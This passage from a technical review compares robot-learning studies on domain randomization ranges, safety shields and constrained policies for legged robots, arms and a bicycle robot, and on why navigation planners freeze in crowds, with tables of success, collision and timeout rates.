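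Josifovski and colleagues attribute the loss to exploration. A slow arm takes longer to explore the space around it, and heavy randomization makes it harder to learn from what it finds. Scores also varied widely across the five training runs with full randomization. A low score alone does not distinguish a policy that has learned badly from one that is too careful.

The first experiment probably made randomization look somewhat more useful than it was. Its policies ran at about a third of the joint speed they had trained with, and removing that mismatch cut the unrandomized policy's stops from 46% to 10%. Part of the benefit of randomization was therefore that it helped policies tolerate a mismatch the team had introduced. Randomization also had other benefits, because the fully randomized policy from the first experiment still lost fewer points (109.1) than the unrandomized policy from the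 second (129.1).

Fine-tuning was the least sensitive to the change of speed. On the arm, it beat the unrandomized policy in all six orders in the first experiment and in five of six in the second. All these hardware scores come from a single model per type or order, and Josifovski and colleagues say more runs on the arm are needed to show whether the differences are statistically significant.

### Three ranges for a walking humanoid

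Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, state the usual warning that very wide randomization ranges can reduce performance under normal conditions because the policy learns conservative behavior. They used three sets of ranges to train walking policies for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid that weighs about 100 kg.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
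|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass, relative to the model | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | up to 5 ms | up to 10 ms | up to 15 ms |
| Forward-speed error | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The wide range gave an error 32% larger than the reference range, consistent with the warning, and the narrow range gave an error 71% larger. A team that went straight from the narrow range to the wide one would therefore have seen the error fall by almost a quarter. The range had almost no effect on sideways and turning speeds.

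These errors were almost certainly measured in simulation. The reference value, 0.2013 m/s before rounding, matches to four decimal places the error that the same kind of policy made in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies had trained in a different simulator, Isaac Gym, so the comparison tests transfer between simulators but not to a physical robot. The team reports tests on the real TOCABI for the reference range and two other training methods, but not for the narrow and wide ranges.

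The error measure also cannot show that the wide-range policy was conservative, because a root-mean-square error rises when the robot walks too slowly, walks too fast or lurches between the two. An average speed would be more informative, and a separate MuJoCo test provides one for the reference range. Those policies were clearly slow, averaging only 0.42 m/s when told to walk at 0.8 m/s. The two tests cannot have used the same conditions, because this shortfall of 0.38 m/s is larger than the error in the table.

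Training against a broad set of disturbances does not have to cause this. In the same simulated test, policies trained with the team's method averaged 0.83 m/s. That method drops most of the usual randomization and instead pushes on the robot's joints during training. A small neural network with random weights sets the strength of the pushes, up to 50 Nm at a joint, based on the robot's current state. The weights are redrawn for every episode. Half of the simulated robots train without pushes so that the policy can still learn a normal gait.

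The faster policies were also more robust. In another simulated test, with 2,048 robots walking for 20 seconds, the faster policies had a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 94.1% for the reference policies. A policy therefore doesn't have to walk as slowly as the reference policies to be robust.

On the physical robot, policies trained with ordinary randomization needed more robustness and showed no sign of the over-caution the warning describes. Policies from all the training methods followed commands about equally well on the laboratory floor. The team then fitted heavier feet and extra batteries and had the robot walk across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick at 0.4 m/s. All three reference-range policies fell, while all three trained with the neural-network pushes got across.

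### Wider starting positions for a grasping arm

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used *AffordSim*, a system that generates simulated demonstrations for robot arms, to train policies to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. The policies learn by copying the demonstrations, so no penalty for accidents pushes them toward caution. The window in which the banana started ranged from a single fixed position to 30 cm in the training simulations, but was always 10 cm in the tests on a physical Franka arm. Each entry below is the number of successes in ten real trials.

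| Training window | Demonstrations | Diffusion Policy | ACT | VLA-adapter | Pi 0.5 | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

VLA-adapter and Pi 0.5 are vision-language-action models, and the other two are smaller policies that work from camera images. A fifth policy never succeeded at any setting. For the other four, training on positions that never came up in the test helped up to 20 cm and made little difference after that.

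Pi 0.5 succeeded with one fewer banana at 30 cm than at 20 cm. With ten trials per setting, the 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 43 percentage points. To reliably detect a real drop from 50% to 40%, the team would have needed nearly 400 trials at each setting.

Extra demonstrations could also explain why successes rose when the window widened from 10 cm to 20 cm. Li and colleagues kept the density of demonstrations constant, so doubling the window's width quadrupled the number of demonstrations. Only the first step, from a fixed position to a 10 cm window, used equal numbers of demonstrations, and successes rose from two to seven.

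Starting position also differs from friction and motor strength because it is visible in the camera image. The policy can reach differently for each position, so varying the position should not slow the robot the way varying the floor does when the robot cannot tell the floors apart. If very wide ranges of starting positions do eventually hurt performance, the more likely reason is that the policy has more situations to learn. The success counts cannot confirm this, because stopping short of the banana and dropping it both count as failures.

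The team also switched whole kinds of variation on and off for the same real task. With varied backgrounds, positions and lighting, Pi 0.5 succeeded in five of ten trials, but without varied positions it succeeded in one of ten. Adding another kind of variation never lowered the success rate of any of the four policies.

### Randomized robots that kept their speed

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* tested in simulation whether removing randomization makes a robot faster, as it should if randomization usually makes robots slow. The test used trails at five levels of difficulty, with 4,000 simulated robots at each. The policy trained with randomized physics and sensor noise averaged about 2.7 m/s, and the one trained without them averaged about 2.6 m/s. The difference was larger on the easiest trails, at 2.74 against 2.41 m/s, and disappeared on the hardest.

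Randomization did seem to reduce survival on those hardest trails, where 78% of the robots trained with it survived, compared with 88% of those trained without it. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference could be chance. For the physical bicycle, there was no speed after unrandomized training to compare with.

The same paper lists "Generalization costs speed" among its lessons, but this refers to training on a variety of trails. The policy that raced outdoors had trained on 46 km of synthetic trails and averaged 3.26 m/s on a real one. A specialist trained on a digital copy of part of the real trail averaged 5.57 m/s, in simulation only. Both trained with randomized physics, so randomization cannot explain the gap. The physical robot also had to deal with roots, loose gravel and imperfect vision, which would have either slowed the specialist too or made it crash.

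The team widened the physics ranges slightly before its last day of outdoor testing. The distance the bicycle covered before falling did not change significantly from the two earlier days in the analysis. The longest run that day averaged about 4.1 m/s, against 3.1 m/s on the previous test day. The higher speed does not prove that wider ranges help, because the team had also changed other settings and the runs may have covered different stretches of trail. It does show that widening the ranges modestly need not make a robot over-cautious.

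Indoors, the team deliberately used randomization to make the bicycle more cautious. The course consisted of a slalom, a ramp, a 1.2 m gap and a landing on a staircase. If the robot rode too fast, it flew over the whole staircase onto the flat ground beyond, and if it rode too slowly, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs. Hitting the edge did no harm in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tires and broke rims, and even carbon frames.

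It took several months of adjusting the randomization and the track to get a policy cautious enough to avoid these accidents but not too cautious to finish. The physical robot completed eight of ten runs, compared with 99% in simulation. A slower robot is not safer on this course, so speed alone is a misleading measure of its caution.

Not all slowness on hardware comes from caution. On a flat indoor circuit, the bicycle took 6.1 seconds per lap in simulation and 6.85 seconds in reality. The team attributes the difference to errors in how the simulator modeled motor behavior and rolling resistance.

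Walking robots can also stay close to the commanded speed. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoids with domain randomization and recordings of human movement. When told to walk forward at 2.0 m/s, the physical Atlas R1 settled within 0.20 m/s of that speed, so it was at most 10% too slow. The simulated robot settled within 0.13 m/s. At 1.2 m/s, the error was 0.06 m/s for the physical robot and 0.03 m/s for the simulated one. At 0.4 m/s, the physical robot's error of 0.12 m/s could mean a larger relative loss of speed, but the reported error does not show whether the robot was too slow or too fast.

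In simulation, these policies took longer to reach high speeds than a comparison policy that had not learned from human movement. All the policies had the same randomization, so it can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower acceleration to the way people speed up in the recordings.

Training in a randomized simulation can even make a slow policy faster. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) began with policies that had learned eight tasks for a multi-fingered robot hand from real demonstrations. They then trained each policy further in a simulator that varied the objects' starting positions and physical properties. They restricted each policy mainly to actions it had already learned from the real data. On the physical robot, average success rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, and the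 robot needed 36.8% fewer steps to succeed.

Yu and colleagues do not compare narrow and wide physics ranges, so the gain can only be attributed to the method as a whole. But in two grasping tasks, they did test removing one disturbance, in which the simulator sometimes knocked the object away after the hand had touched it. Without these knocks in training, success on the physical robot dropped from 100% to 95%, and the hand recovered less reliably after a miss. A robot that has practiced recovering can move quickly on its first attempt because it can try again if it misses.

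### When wider ranges do not bring safety

Lee's advice to measure what you can and randomize only the rest fits these results better than a blanket warning against wide ranges. The KUKA arm results at low joint speed show that randomization can be too strong for a policy to learn well, and TOCABI performed worse in simulation with a wide range. But none of these hardware results shows that a wider range made a robot slower without making it safer.

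Widening the randomization ranges does not guarantee safety either. In a simulated race-car test of SPiDR, As and colleagues widened the ranges, and the policy was still not safe. A policy can do well on average across the simulated cars and still commit violations on some of them. A team that widens the ranges to prevent accidents may therefore make its robot slower without making it much safer.

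The bicycle had a similar problem on real ground. Its team trained it with cautious friction coefficients, between 0.5 and 1.2, but wheel slip on dry gravel still ended 20 of the 67 outdoor runs in the team's failure analysis, usually in tight corners or on sideways slopes.

One explanation is that a range can only cover the kinds of error that the simulator can represent. Cha and colleagues express this with the equation of motion for a robot's joints:

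M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_input + τ_DR(s; p)

The left side contains the effects of inertia, motion, gravity and ground contact at the simulator's standard settings. On the right, τ_input is the torque the policy commands. The last term, τ_DR, contains everything that randomization changes. It acts like an extra torque that depends on the robot's state s and on the randomized parameters p, such as mass or friction. Widening the ranges of p allows larger values of this torque, but the simulator's equations still fix its form. If the real robot differs from the model in a way that no choice of p can reproduce, the wider ranges still don't include it.

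The team tested such a case in simulation by adding a spring to every joint that pulled it back toward its starting position. None of the policies had been trained with these springs. At a commanded walking speed of 0.8 m/s, two of the three reference-range policies collapsed, and the third averaged 0.00 m/s. The policies trained with neural-network pushes still averaged 0.36 m/s.

Narrowing the randomization ranges would not have helped the third robot, because the springs were already outside them. Someone who saw only that robot might still conclude that too much randomization had made it over-cautious.

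## Hardware comparisons of constrained and shielded policies

Several groups have compared constrained or filtered policies with less cautious ones on physical robots, mostly small four-legged Unitree models. In these trials, policies trained under a safety constraint were usually slower than fast policies guarded by a filter, and they were no safer. Few filtered runs on hardware timed out. The high timeout rates come from simulation, often on more crowded courses.

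### A fast policy and a predictor of its failures

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a design, trained entirely in simulation, that later work has copied, extended and criticized. The fast policy has seven to nine seconds to reach a target up to about 8 m away. It earns a bonus for forward speed and loses 100 points for a collision. On the Unitree Go1, a quadruped that weighs about 12 kg, it reached a top speed of 3.1 m/s. Most earlier legged robots that avoided obstacles stayed below 1 m/s.

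The fast policy still hits things, so a second network predicts when it is about to fail. This predictor receives the robot's velocity, the position of the target and the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions. Let f(s) be positive if the robot is in a collision in state s and negative otherwise. Let g(s) be zero or negative within 0.5 m of the target and positive elsewhere. If s′ is the state that follows s under the fast policy, the network learns the value

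V(s) = max{f(s), min{g(s), V(s′)}}

apart from a discount factor very close to 1. The value is positive if the fast policy will fail from s, and zero or negative if it will succeed. To see why, work backwards from the end of a run. At the target, g is at most zero and f is negative, so V is at most zero, and the equation passes that result back to every earlier state. In a collision, f is positive, so V is positive there and in all the states that led to it. He and colleagues also set the value after the last time step to infinity, so running out of time counts as a failure too. The network learned from 200,000 simulated episodes of the fast policy.

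The shield takes over when the predicted value reaches −0.05. It searches for the velocity that would bring the robot closest to its target in the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the predicted value below −0.05. A separate recovery policy then brings the robot to that velocity as quickly as it can. The recovery policy was trained on forward speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, so a takeover slows a running robot considerably, but the search still ranks moving toward the target above standing still.

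### Collisions traded for timeouts in simulation

He and colleagues compared this system with the fast policy alone and with a constrained baseline. The baseline has the same observations and rewards as the fast policy but is trained with a safety constraint and a Lagrange multiplier. The team also doubled and halved the speed bonus for each system. The simulated test had eight obstacles in 22 m², while training had up to eight in 55 m². Each entry is the average of three training runs.

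| System | Speed bonus | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | doubled | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 m/s |
| | normal | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| | halved | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Fast policy with shield | doubled | 78.9% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 2.15 m/s |
| | normal | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| | halved | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
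| Constrained baseline | doubled | 82.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 1.69 m/s |
| | normal | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| | halved | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 m/s |

With the normal bonus, all three systems completed between 77% and 79% of episodes. The shield lowered the collision rate by 16.0 percentage points and raised the timeout rate by 14.2, while the constraint lowered collisions by 12.6 points and raised timeouts by 12.5. Neither method reduced the number of completed tasks, but the shielded robot was 13% slower than the fast policy and the constrained one was 41% slower. Both slowdowns are probably larger than this, since the averages exclude runs that timed out.

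Halving the speed bonus helped the fast policy, which had fewer collisions and completed more episodes. The constrained policy's collision rate fell by another 1.7 percentage points, but its timeout rate rose by 30 points, so its success rate fell by 28.3 points. That is about 18 extra timeouts for each collision avoided, which is over-cautious by almost any reasonable scoring. The speed bonus had probably kept the constrained policy moving. Even with the normal bonus, its timeout rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

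A natural suspicion is that the shield's own threshold sets its caution. He and colleagues tried four values in simulation:

| Threshold | Success | Collision | Remaining episodes (timeouts) | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 78.0% | 5.0% | 17.0% | 2.08 m/s |
| −0.01 | 78.1% | 5.8% | 16.1% | 2.08 m/s |
| −0.05 | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| −0.1 | 75.8% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 2.05 m/s |

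The strictest threshold had the fewest collisions and the most timeouts, but the differences between thresholds were about as large as the variation between training runs. A change in the predictor's training data had a much larger effect. In the standard version, He and colleagues raised the failure signal gradually over the last ten time steps before each collision, so the predictor learned to warn earlier. Without this gradual increase, collisions rose from 5.7% to 14.7%, timeouts fell from 15.2% to 3.6% and average speed rose from 2.08 to 2.27 m/s. An engineer who tunes only the threshold could therefore miss most of the available trade-off between safety and speed.

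The team also added the shield to the constrained baseline. Collisions fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but success fell from 77.4% to 70.5%, speed fell from 1.41 to 1.22 m/s, and timeouts roughly doubled to 26.7%. By contrast, the shield had slightly raised the fast policy's success rate. The constrained policy already collided less, so the shield had fewer collisions to prevent, but it still slowed the robot down.

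### Three sites with a physical robot

He and colleagues then ran all three systems on a physical Go1 in a dim, narrow corridor, a furnished hall and an open playground with few obstacles. The shielded robot succeeded in nine or ten of ten trials at each site. Without the shield, the fast policy was the quickest but had more collisions. The constrained baseline was safer than the fast policy, but slower and less safe than the shielded robot.

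The shielded robot's speed also depended on its surroundings. In demonstration runs it averaged 2.3 m/s outdoors, 2.1 m/s in a hall and 1.5 m/s in a dim corridor with people in it. Its only collision in the corridor trials happened because the vision network missed an object in the poor light, a problem that a stricter threshold would not have fixed.

Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%. The sites were also less crowded than the simulated test, so the near absence of failures does not show that the shield's 15% timeout rate in simulation disappears on hardware. A four-cell comparison would need the same obstacle layouts in simulation and on hardware. He and colleagues warn that dense obstacles can trap the robot, and they suggest memory or a route hint as remedies.

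### Slippery floors and heavy loads

The shield's predictor does not account for the floor or the robot's load. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, tested the consequences on a physical Go1 in a maze, first on a normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle. Their own filter estimates how far the robot has recently strayed from its commanded motion and assumes that disturbances of that size will push the robot in the worst possible direction. Unlike the shield, it does not depend on a particular policy, so they could also use it with four other controllers.

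| Physical Go1 | Normal floor: success / collision / timeout | Slippery floor: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 9 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 9 / 0 |
| Fast policy with the shield from He and colleagues | 9 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 8 / 0 |
| Fast policy with the new filter | 10 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 1 / 1 |
| Four other controllers, no filter | 10 / 30 / 0 | 1 / 39 / 0 |
| Four other controllers with the new filter | 37 / 1 / 2 | 32 / 8 / 0 |

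Across all five controllers and both floors, the new filter raised successes from 21 to 87 in 100 trials, with three timeouts. This is strong hardware evidence that a filter can prevent accidents without replacing most of them with timeouts. The gain is large partly because the baselines are weak. Two of the four other controllers head straight for the target and don't try to avoid obstacles.

However, a robot can lose much of its speed without timing out. In Lin and colleagues' simulated tests, the new filter cut the fast policy's average speed from 2.10 to 1.22 m/s, but none of the 100 trials timed out. The target was 10 m from the start and the limit was 60 seconds, so a robot moving in a straight line at 0.17 m/s would still finish in time. On a delivery route, the same filter would make each trip take about 70% longer.

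Zhong, Zhang and colleagues addressed the same weakness in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) with BAS, a direct successor to the 2024 system. BAS estimates the robot's load, center of mass and floor friction from its last 50 observations, and gives those estimates to both the fast policy and the failure predictor.

On a physical Go1, the team compared BAS with the 2024 system and with a constrained policy that adapts to the physics differently. They timed each system over 2.4 m from a standing start with no obstacles and averaged three runs. In eight further trials per condition, the robot had to reach a target and return without hitting anything.

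| Physical Go1 | Ordinary floor | 5 kg load | Wet grass slope | Slippery floor | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAS | 1.39 s, 8/8 | 1.67 s, 7/8 | 1.50 s, 5/8 | 1.09 s, 6/8 | 26/32 |
| He and colleagues | 1.52 s, 7/8 | 2.37 s, 1/8 | 1.67 s, 3/8 | 1.40 s, 0/8 | 11/32 |
| Constrained policy | 1.76 s, 6/8 | 1.92 s, 5/8 | 1.85 s, 0/8 | 2.02 s, 2/8 | 13/32 |

The timed runs are a good test for needless caution because there was nothing to hit. The constrained policy took 27% longer than BAS on the ordinary floor and 85% longer on the slippery floor. It still succeeded in only two of eight trials on the slippery floor and in none on the grass slope, so its slowness added little safety there. The constrained policy also differs from BAS in how it adapts, so the constraint may not be the only reason it was slow.

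With the 5 kg load, the 2024 system was slower than the constrained policy, and Zhong and colleagues report that it could not turn 90 degrees. Some of its failures may therefore not have involved collisions. The success counts do not separate accidents from timeouts, although the paper's abstract gives BAS a collision rate 2.36 times lower than its predecessor's. That figure is the ratio of the two success rates, while the failure rates, 19% and 66%, differ by a factor of 3.5.

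In simulation, where Zhong and colleagues did count timeouts, the BAS shield cut collisions from 10.4% to 1.1% and raised timeouts from 0.7% to 5.1%. Success rose from 89.0% to 93.8%, so about half of the prevented collisions became completed runs. In the 2024 test, almost all of the prevented collisions became timeouts. A constrained policy with the same estimator as BAS but no shield succeeded in 90.4% of episodes, collided in 3.2% and timed out in 6.4%. Its peak speed was 9% below that of the unshielded fast policy, compared with 31% in the 2024 test. How much a constraint slows the robot evidently depends a great deal on the course and the training setup.

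### Caution about the simulator itself

SPiDR instead penalizes actions whose results differ between simulators. In hardware tests, As and colleagues compared it with a baseline that had the same constraint and randomization but no such penalty, so the two differed only in SPiDR's extra pessimism.

On the physical race car, the more cautious policy was slower and scored better. The car had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and hitting one incurred a safety cost that grew with the car's kinetic energy. In five trials per policy, the faster baseline often overshot the target and exceeded the safety budget, which it had met in simulation.

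As and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training with a smaller safety budget. On the real car, this lowered the safety cost but did not bring it within the limit. When the training budget was zero, the algorithm did not converge to a policy that met it.

The second test ran each policy ten times on a physical Go1. The robot followed velocity commands, and the safety cost counted each time step in which a joint entered the outer part of its range. The team measured both policies in simulation and on the robot. Both scores fell by a similar amount at transfer, so the extra caution caused little or no extra loss. SPiDR finished every trial without a fall and stayed within budget, which the baseline did not. But the commanded forward speeds were at most 0.45 m/s, so the test could not have shown a loss of speed in fast running.

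RAMU, a second pessimistic method, did far worse. This earlier algorithm gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. Its policy followed the commands in only 12% of trials, and in the rest the robot fell rather than froze. As and colleagues attribute this mainly to RAMU's training in a single simulated environment without domain randomization, and they used its default settings. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether pessimism itself makes a robot fall, but it does show that a method designed for caution can produce a policy that isn't cautious or useful on the real robot.

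### Why some designs lose less speed

How much a constraint slows a robot depends largely on what the robot has to avoid. A policy can respect a limit on joint angles by changing its gait, since many gaits still reach the commanded speed. When obstacles stand between the robot and its target, it has fewer options, and a detour or a slower approach always takes longer.

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, also tested a filter that enforces limits on joint position, speed and torque and prevents the robot from hitting itself. A physical Kinova arm moved back and forth between two points 20 cm apart, with and without the filter. Statistical analysis bounded any deviation the filter added to the arm's usual path below half a millimeter. When the team changed the arm's reference posture, the unfiltered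 arm ran past a joint limit and stopped because this triggered the hardware's emergency shutdown, while the filtered arm stayed within its limits.

On a physical Unitree H1 humanoid, the same filter reduced limit violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. The policy had already trained with a safety method, but training alone had not kept it within its limits. The robot's velocity command was zero in these runs, so they don't measure whether the filter slows walking. In simulated tests on uneven ground, the median time until a fall or other failure was 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter.

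A filter also costs less when it acts only where it is needed. Lin and colleagues' simulated comparison shows how much this can vary for one fast policy:

| Filter on the fast policy (simulation) | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful | Share of time the filter acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.10 m/s | 0% |
| Shield from He and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2.03 m/s | 3% |
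| New filter | 91% | 9% | 0% | 1.22 m/s | 59% |
| New filter without its error margin | 81% | 19% | 0% | 1.70 m/s | 28% |
| New filter without disturbance estimates | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.98 m/s | 62% |

The 2024 shield barely slows the robot here because it rarely intervenes, and it prevents few collisions. The new filter adds a 0.49 m margin to allow for errors in the network's danger predictions. This margin slows the robot by about half a meter per second and cuts collisions by ten percentage points, so it works as a safety margin on these courses. In tight corridors, the team had to run the physical robot without the margin.

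In the last row, unlike the others, the robot became both slower and less safe. Two other simulated controllers also became slower and had more collisions when the team removed the disturbance estimates. BAS showed a similar pattern. When Zhong and colleagues trained its policy only on the estimator's output, without the true physics early on, the estimation error grew almost ninefold. In simulation, timeouts rose from 4% to 31% and collisions from 3% to 16%. The policy may also have learned less well that way. Still, both results suggest that better information about the floor and the load can reduce timeouts and accidents together, which adjusting a threshold is unlikely to do.

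The robot's behavior after a filter acts also matters. The 2024 recovery policy keeps looking for a safe way toward the target, unlike the hard stop that Malmir and colleagues tried in simulation. The physical delivery robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) drives at a constant forward speed, so its filters can avoid obstacles only by steering. This keeps the robot from freezing but also prevents it from waiting for a gap.

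Another option is to train the policy with its filter active. If the policy trains without the filter, its commands always take effect in training, but some of them do not on the real robot. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Nav*, train a quadruped's navigation policy and its control barrier function together. The network continually adjusts the filter's α, which limits how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. They argue that a fixed α makes robots stall in narrow passages. Training also penalizes getting stuck and large corrections by the filter. On the hardest simulated courses, the robot succeeded in 90% of trials, collided in 5% and timed out in 5%. The policy also guided a physical Unitree Go2 out of a maze it had not been trained on, without further training.

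Planning further ahead can also help. *Layered Safety* (2026) compares three filters on a physical Go2: a slow one that plans ahead, a fast one that reacts to the current moment, and a combination of the two. The reactive filter was robust, but its motions were far from optimal. The planning filter updated too slowly to handle moving objects. The combination had the highest success rate in every experiment, including one where researchers rolled a yoga ball at a humanoid.

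Even a combination of this kind can freeze. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) uses a two-stage filter as a baseline, almost certainly in simulation, since the filter ran at idealized update rates. All of its failures among moving obstacles were collisions, while all 11 among fixed obstacles were timeouts. Doubling the time limit to 80 seconds turned three of the timeouts into successes, so three of the robots had only been slow and the other eight were stuck.

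## Reports of robots that stop near people, walls and safety limits

A robot that stops near a person or a wall may have learned too much caution in simulation, but many reported stalls have other causes, and training a less cautious policy would fix few of those. Some robots stop because a conventional planner finds no safe path. Others stop because their sensor readings are unlike any in their training, or because they trigger a protective limit. In San Francisco, robotaxis stood still while waiting for a human to confirm their next move.

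### Why a crowd leaves no safe path

The best-known kind of stall can occur without simulation training. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how an ordinary path planner fails in a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe and the robot freezes.

One cause is growing uncertainty about where people will be. A planner estimates each person's position and velocity from sensor data and extrapolates them. A common method, the Kalman filter, assumes that people keep walking at a roughly constant velocity, apart from random accelerations. It stores its uncertainty in a matrix Σ, which changes with each step of the forecast:

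Σ(t+1) = AΣ(t)Aᵀ + FWFᵀ

Here A advances position and velocity by one step, W is the size of the random accelerations, and F converts them into changes in position and velocity. A new measurement would shrink the uncertainty Σ, but future steps have no measurements, so Σ keeps growing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people 4 m apart are walking side by side toward a robot and will reach it in three seconds. The robot's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 m for each person's sideways position and 0.3 m/s for their sideways velocity. Ignoring random accelerations, the standard deviation of each person's sideways position after t seconds is √(0.1² + (0.3t)²) metres. If the planner keeps two standard deviations away from each person, the usable gap between them is 3.6 m wide now, 2.7 m after one second and 0.4 m after three, which is too narrow for a robot 0.5 m wide.

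The predicted gap widens again as the two people approach the robot, because the forecast then covers less time. In a crowd, though, more people are walking behind them, and uncertainty about where those people will go closes the next predicted gap.

Better prediction helps a robot move through sparse crowds, but in a dense enough crowd the robot would freeze even if it knew everyone's path in advance. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes several projects that tried to improve prediction, either by modeling more accurately how people walk or by capping the uncertainty, since the robot will soon measure again and replan.

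To show this, Trautman writes the expected cost of a robot path f_R as

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df

where f_1 to f_n are the paths of n people, z is what the robot has observed, and c adds up the length of the robot's path and the penalties for collisions. With perfect prediction, the probability p puts all its weight on the paths that people will really take. The robot then has to fit into whatever space those paths leave free. Each extra person uses up some of that space while the floor area stays the same, so the lowest achievable cost keeps rising. Uncertainty makes this worse on average, because the robot has to choose one path that suits many possible crowds.

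Even a small group can cause the problem. If three friends walk abreast down a corridor, a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap, so the robot has to go around them or stop, even if they would step aside.

### How modelling cooperation restores a path

The faulty assumption is that people's paths do not depend on the robot's. Trautman shows an example from recordings of pedestrians in which a group walked shoulder to shoulder toward a single person, then spread out to make room. He therefore predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's, with the joint probability

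p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z)

The method first forecasts the paths of the robot and each person separately. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. The method then multiplies these forecasts by an interaction term that is small when two paths come too close. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination of paths and recalculates as new measurements arrive.

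Suppose two people are on course to leave a gap of 0.4 m and the robot needs 0.8 m, so each person would have to move 0.2 m aside. If the forecast for each person has a sideways standard deviation of 0.3 m, a shift of that size is exp(−½ × (0.2/0.3)²) = 0.80 times as probable as walking straight on, and the two shifts together are 0.64 times as probable. The spread in the forecast, which blocked the path before, now represents room for people to move. The interaction term almost rules out combinations in which the robot passes and nobody moves. The most probable combination may therefore be that both people step aside and the robot goes between them, unless the robot has an easy detour.

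Trautman rejects a simpler model in which people always give way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if someone keeps walking straight ahead, that is evidence they aren't cooperating, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman tested these ideas on a physical wheeled robot in a Caltech dining hall, in 488 runs held mostly at busy times. Overhead cameras tracked the diners. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner, which also predicted which food counters people were heading for, performed about as well as human remote operators. A noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, instead of stopping, it swerved so far to make way for diners that the robot hit a wall.

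A third planner had an explicit stop rule. Every tenth of a second, it predicted people's movements about half a second ahead and evaluated forward speeds from zero to 0.3 m/s. It discarded any speed with a collision probability above 30% and chose the fastest of the rest. If none was left, the robot stopped. This planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

Stopping may also make people less likely to make room for a robot, because a still robot is easier to overlook. Diners barely noticed an early version of the robot when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre, partly because it was too short. Trautman gave it a taller body, a sun hat and a tablet that played a moving picture, and programmed it to keep moving, because motion attracts attention.

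### Learned policies among pedestrians

Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid stalling, because a policy that practises among people who step aside can learn that gaps open. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a policy, trained for corridors and doorways, and compares it with a standard planner from the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robotics software. The comparison was entirely in simulation, with a time limit of 125 seconds.

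| Pedestrians | Conventional planner: success / collision / timeout | Learned policy: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% / 2.5% / 7.0% | 98.0% / 2.0% / 0% |
| 6 | 77.5% / 3.5% / 19.0% | 95.5% / 4.5% / 0% |
| 8 | 74.0% / 3.0% / 23.0% | 88.5% / 11.5% / 0% |
| 12 | 70.3% / 2.7% / 25.7% | 88.0% / 12.0% / 0% |
| 16 | 62.0% / 2.7% / 35.0% | 80.5% / 19.5% / 0% |

The planner had few collisions because it often stood still after repeatedly failing to find a path. The learned policy never timed out, but with 16 pedestrians it had about seven times as many collisions as the planner, nearly all of them with people.

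Whether the learned policy or the planner is better depends on how bad a collision is. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, a timeout 0 and a collision −c. With 16 pedestrians, the densest crowd, the learned policy scores 80.5 − 19.5c per hundred trips and the planner 62 − 2.7c. The planner is therefore better if c is above about 1.1, which means hitting a person only has to be slightly worse than losing one delivery. With six pedestrians, the planner is better only if c is above about 18.

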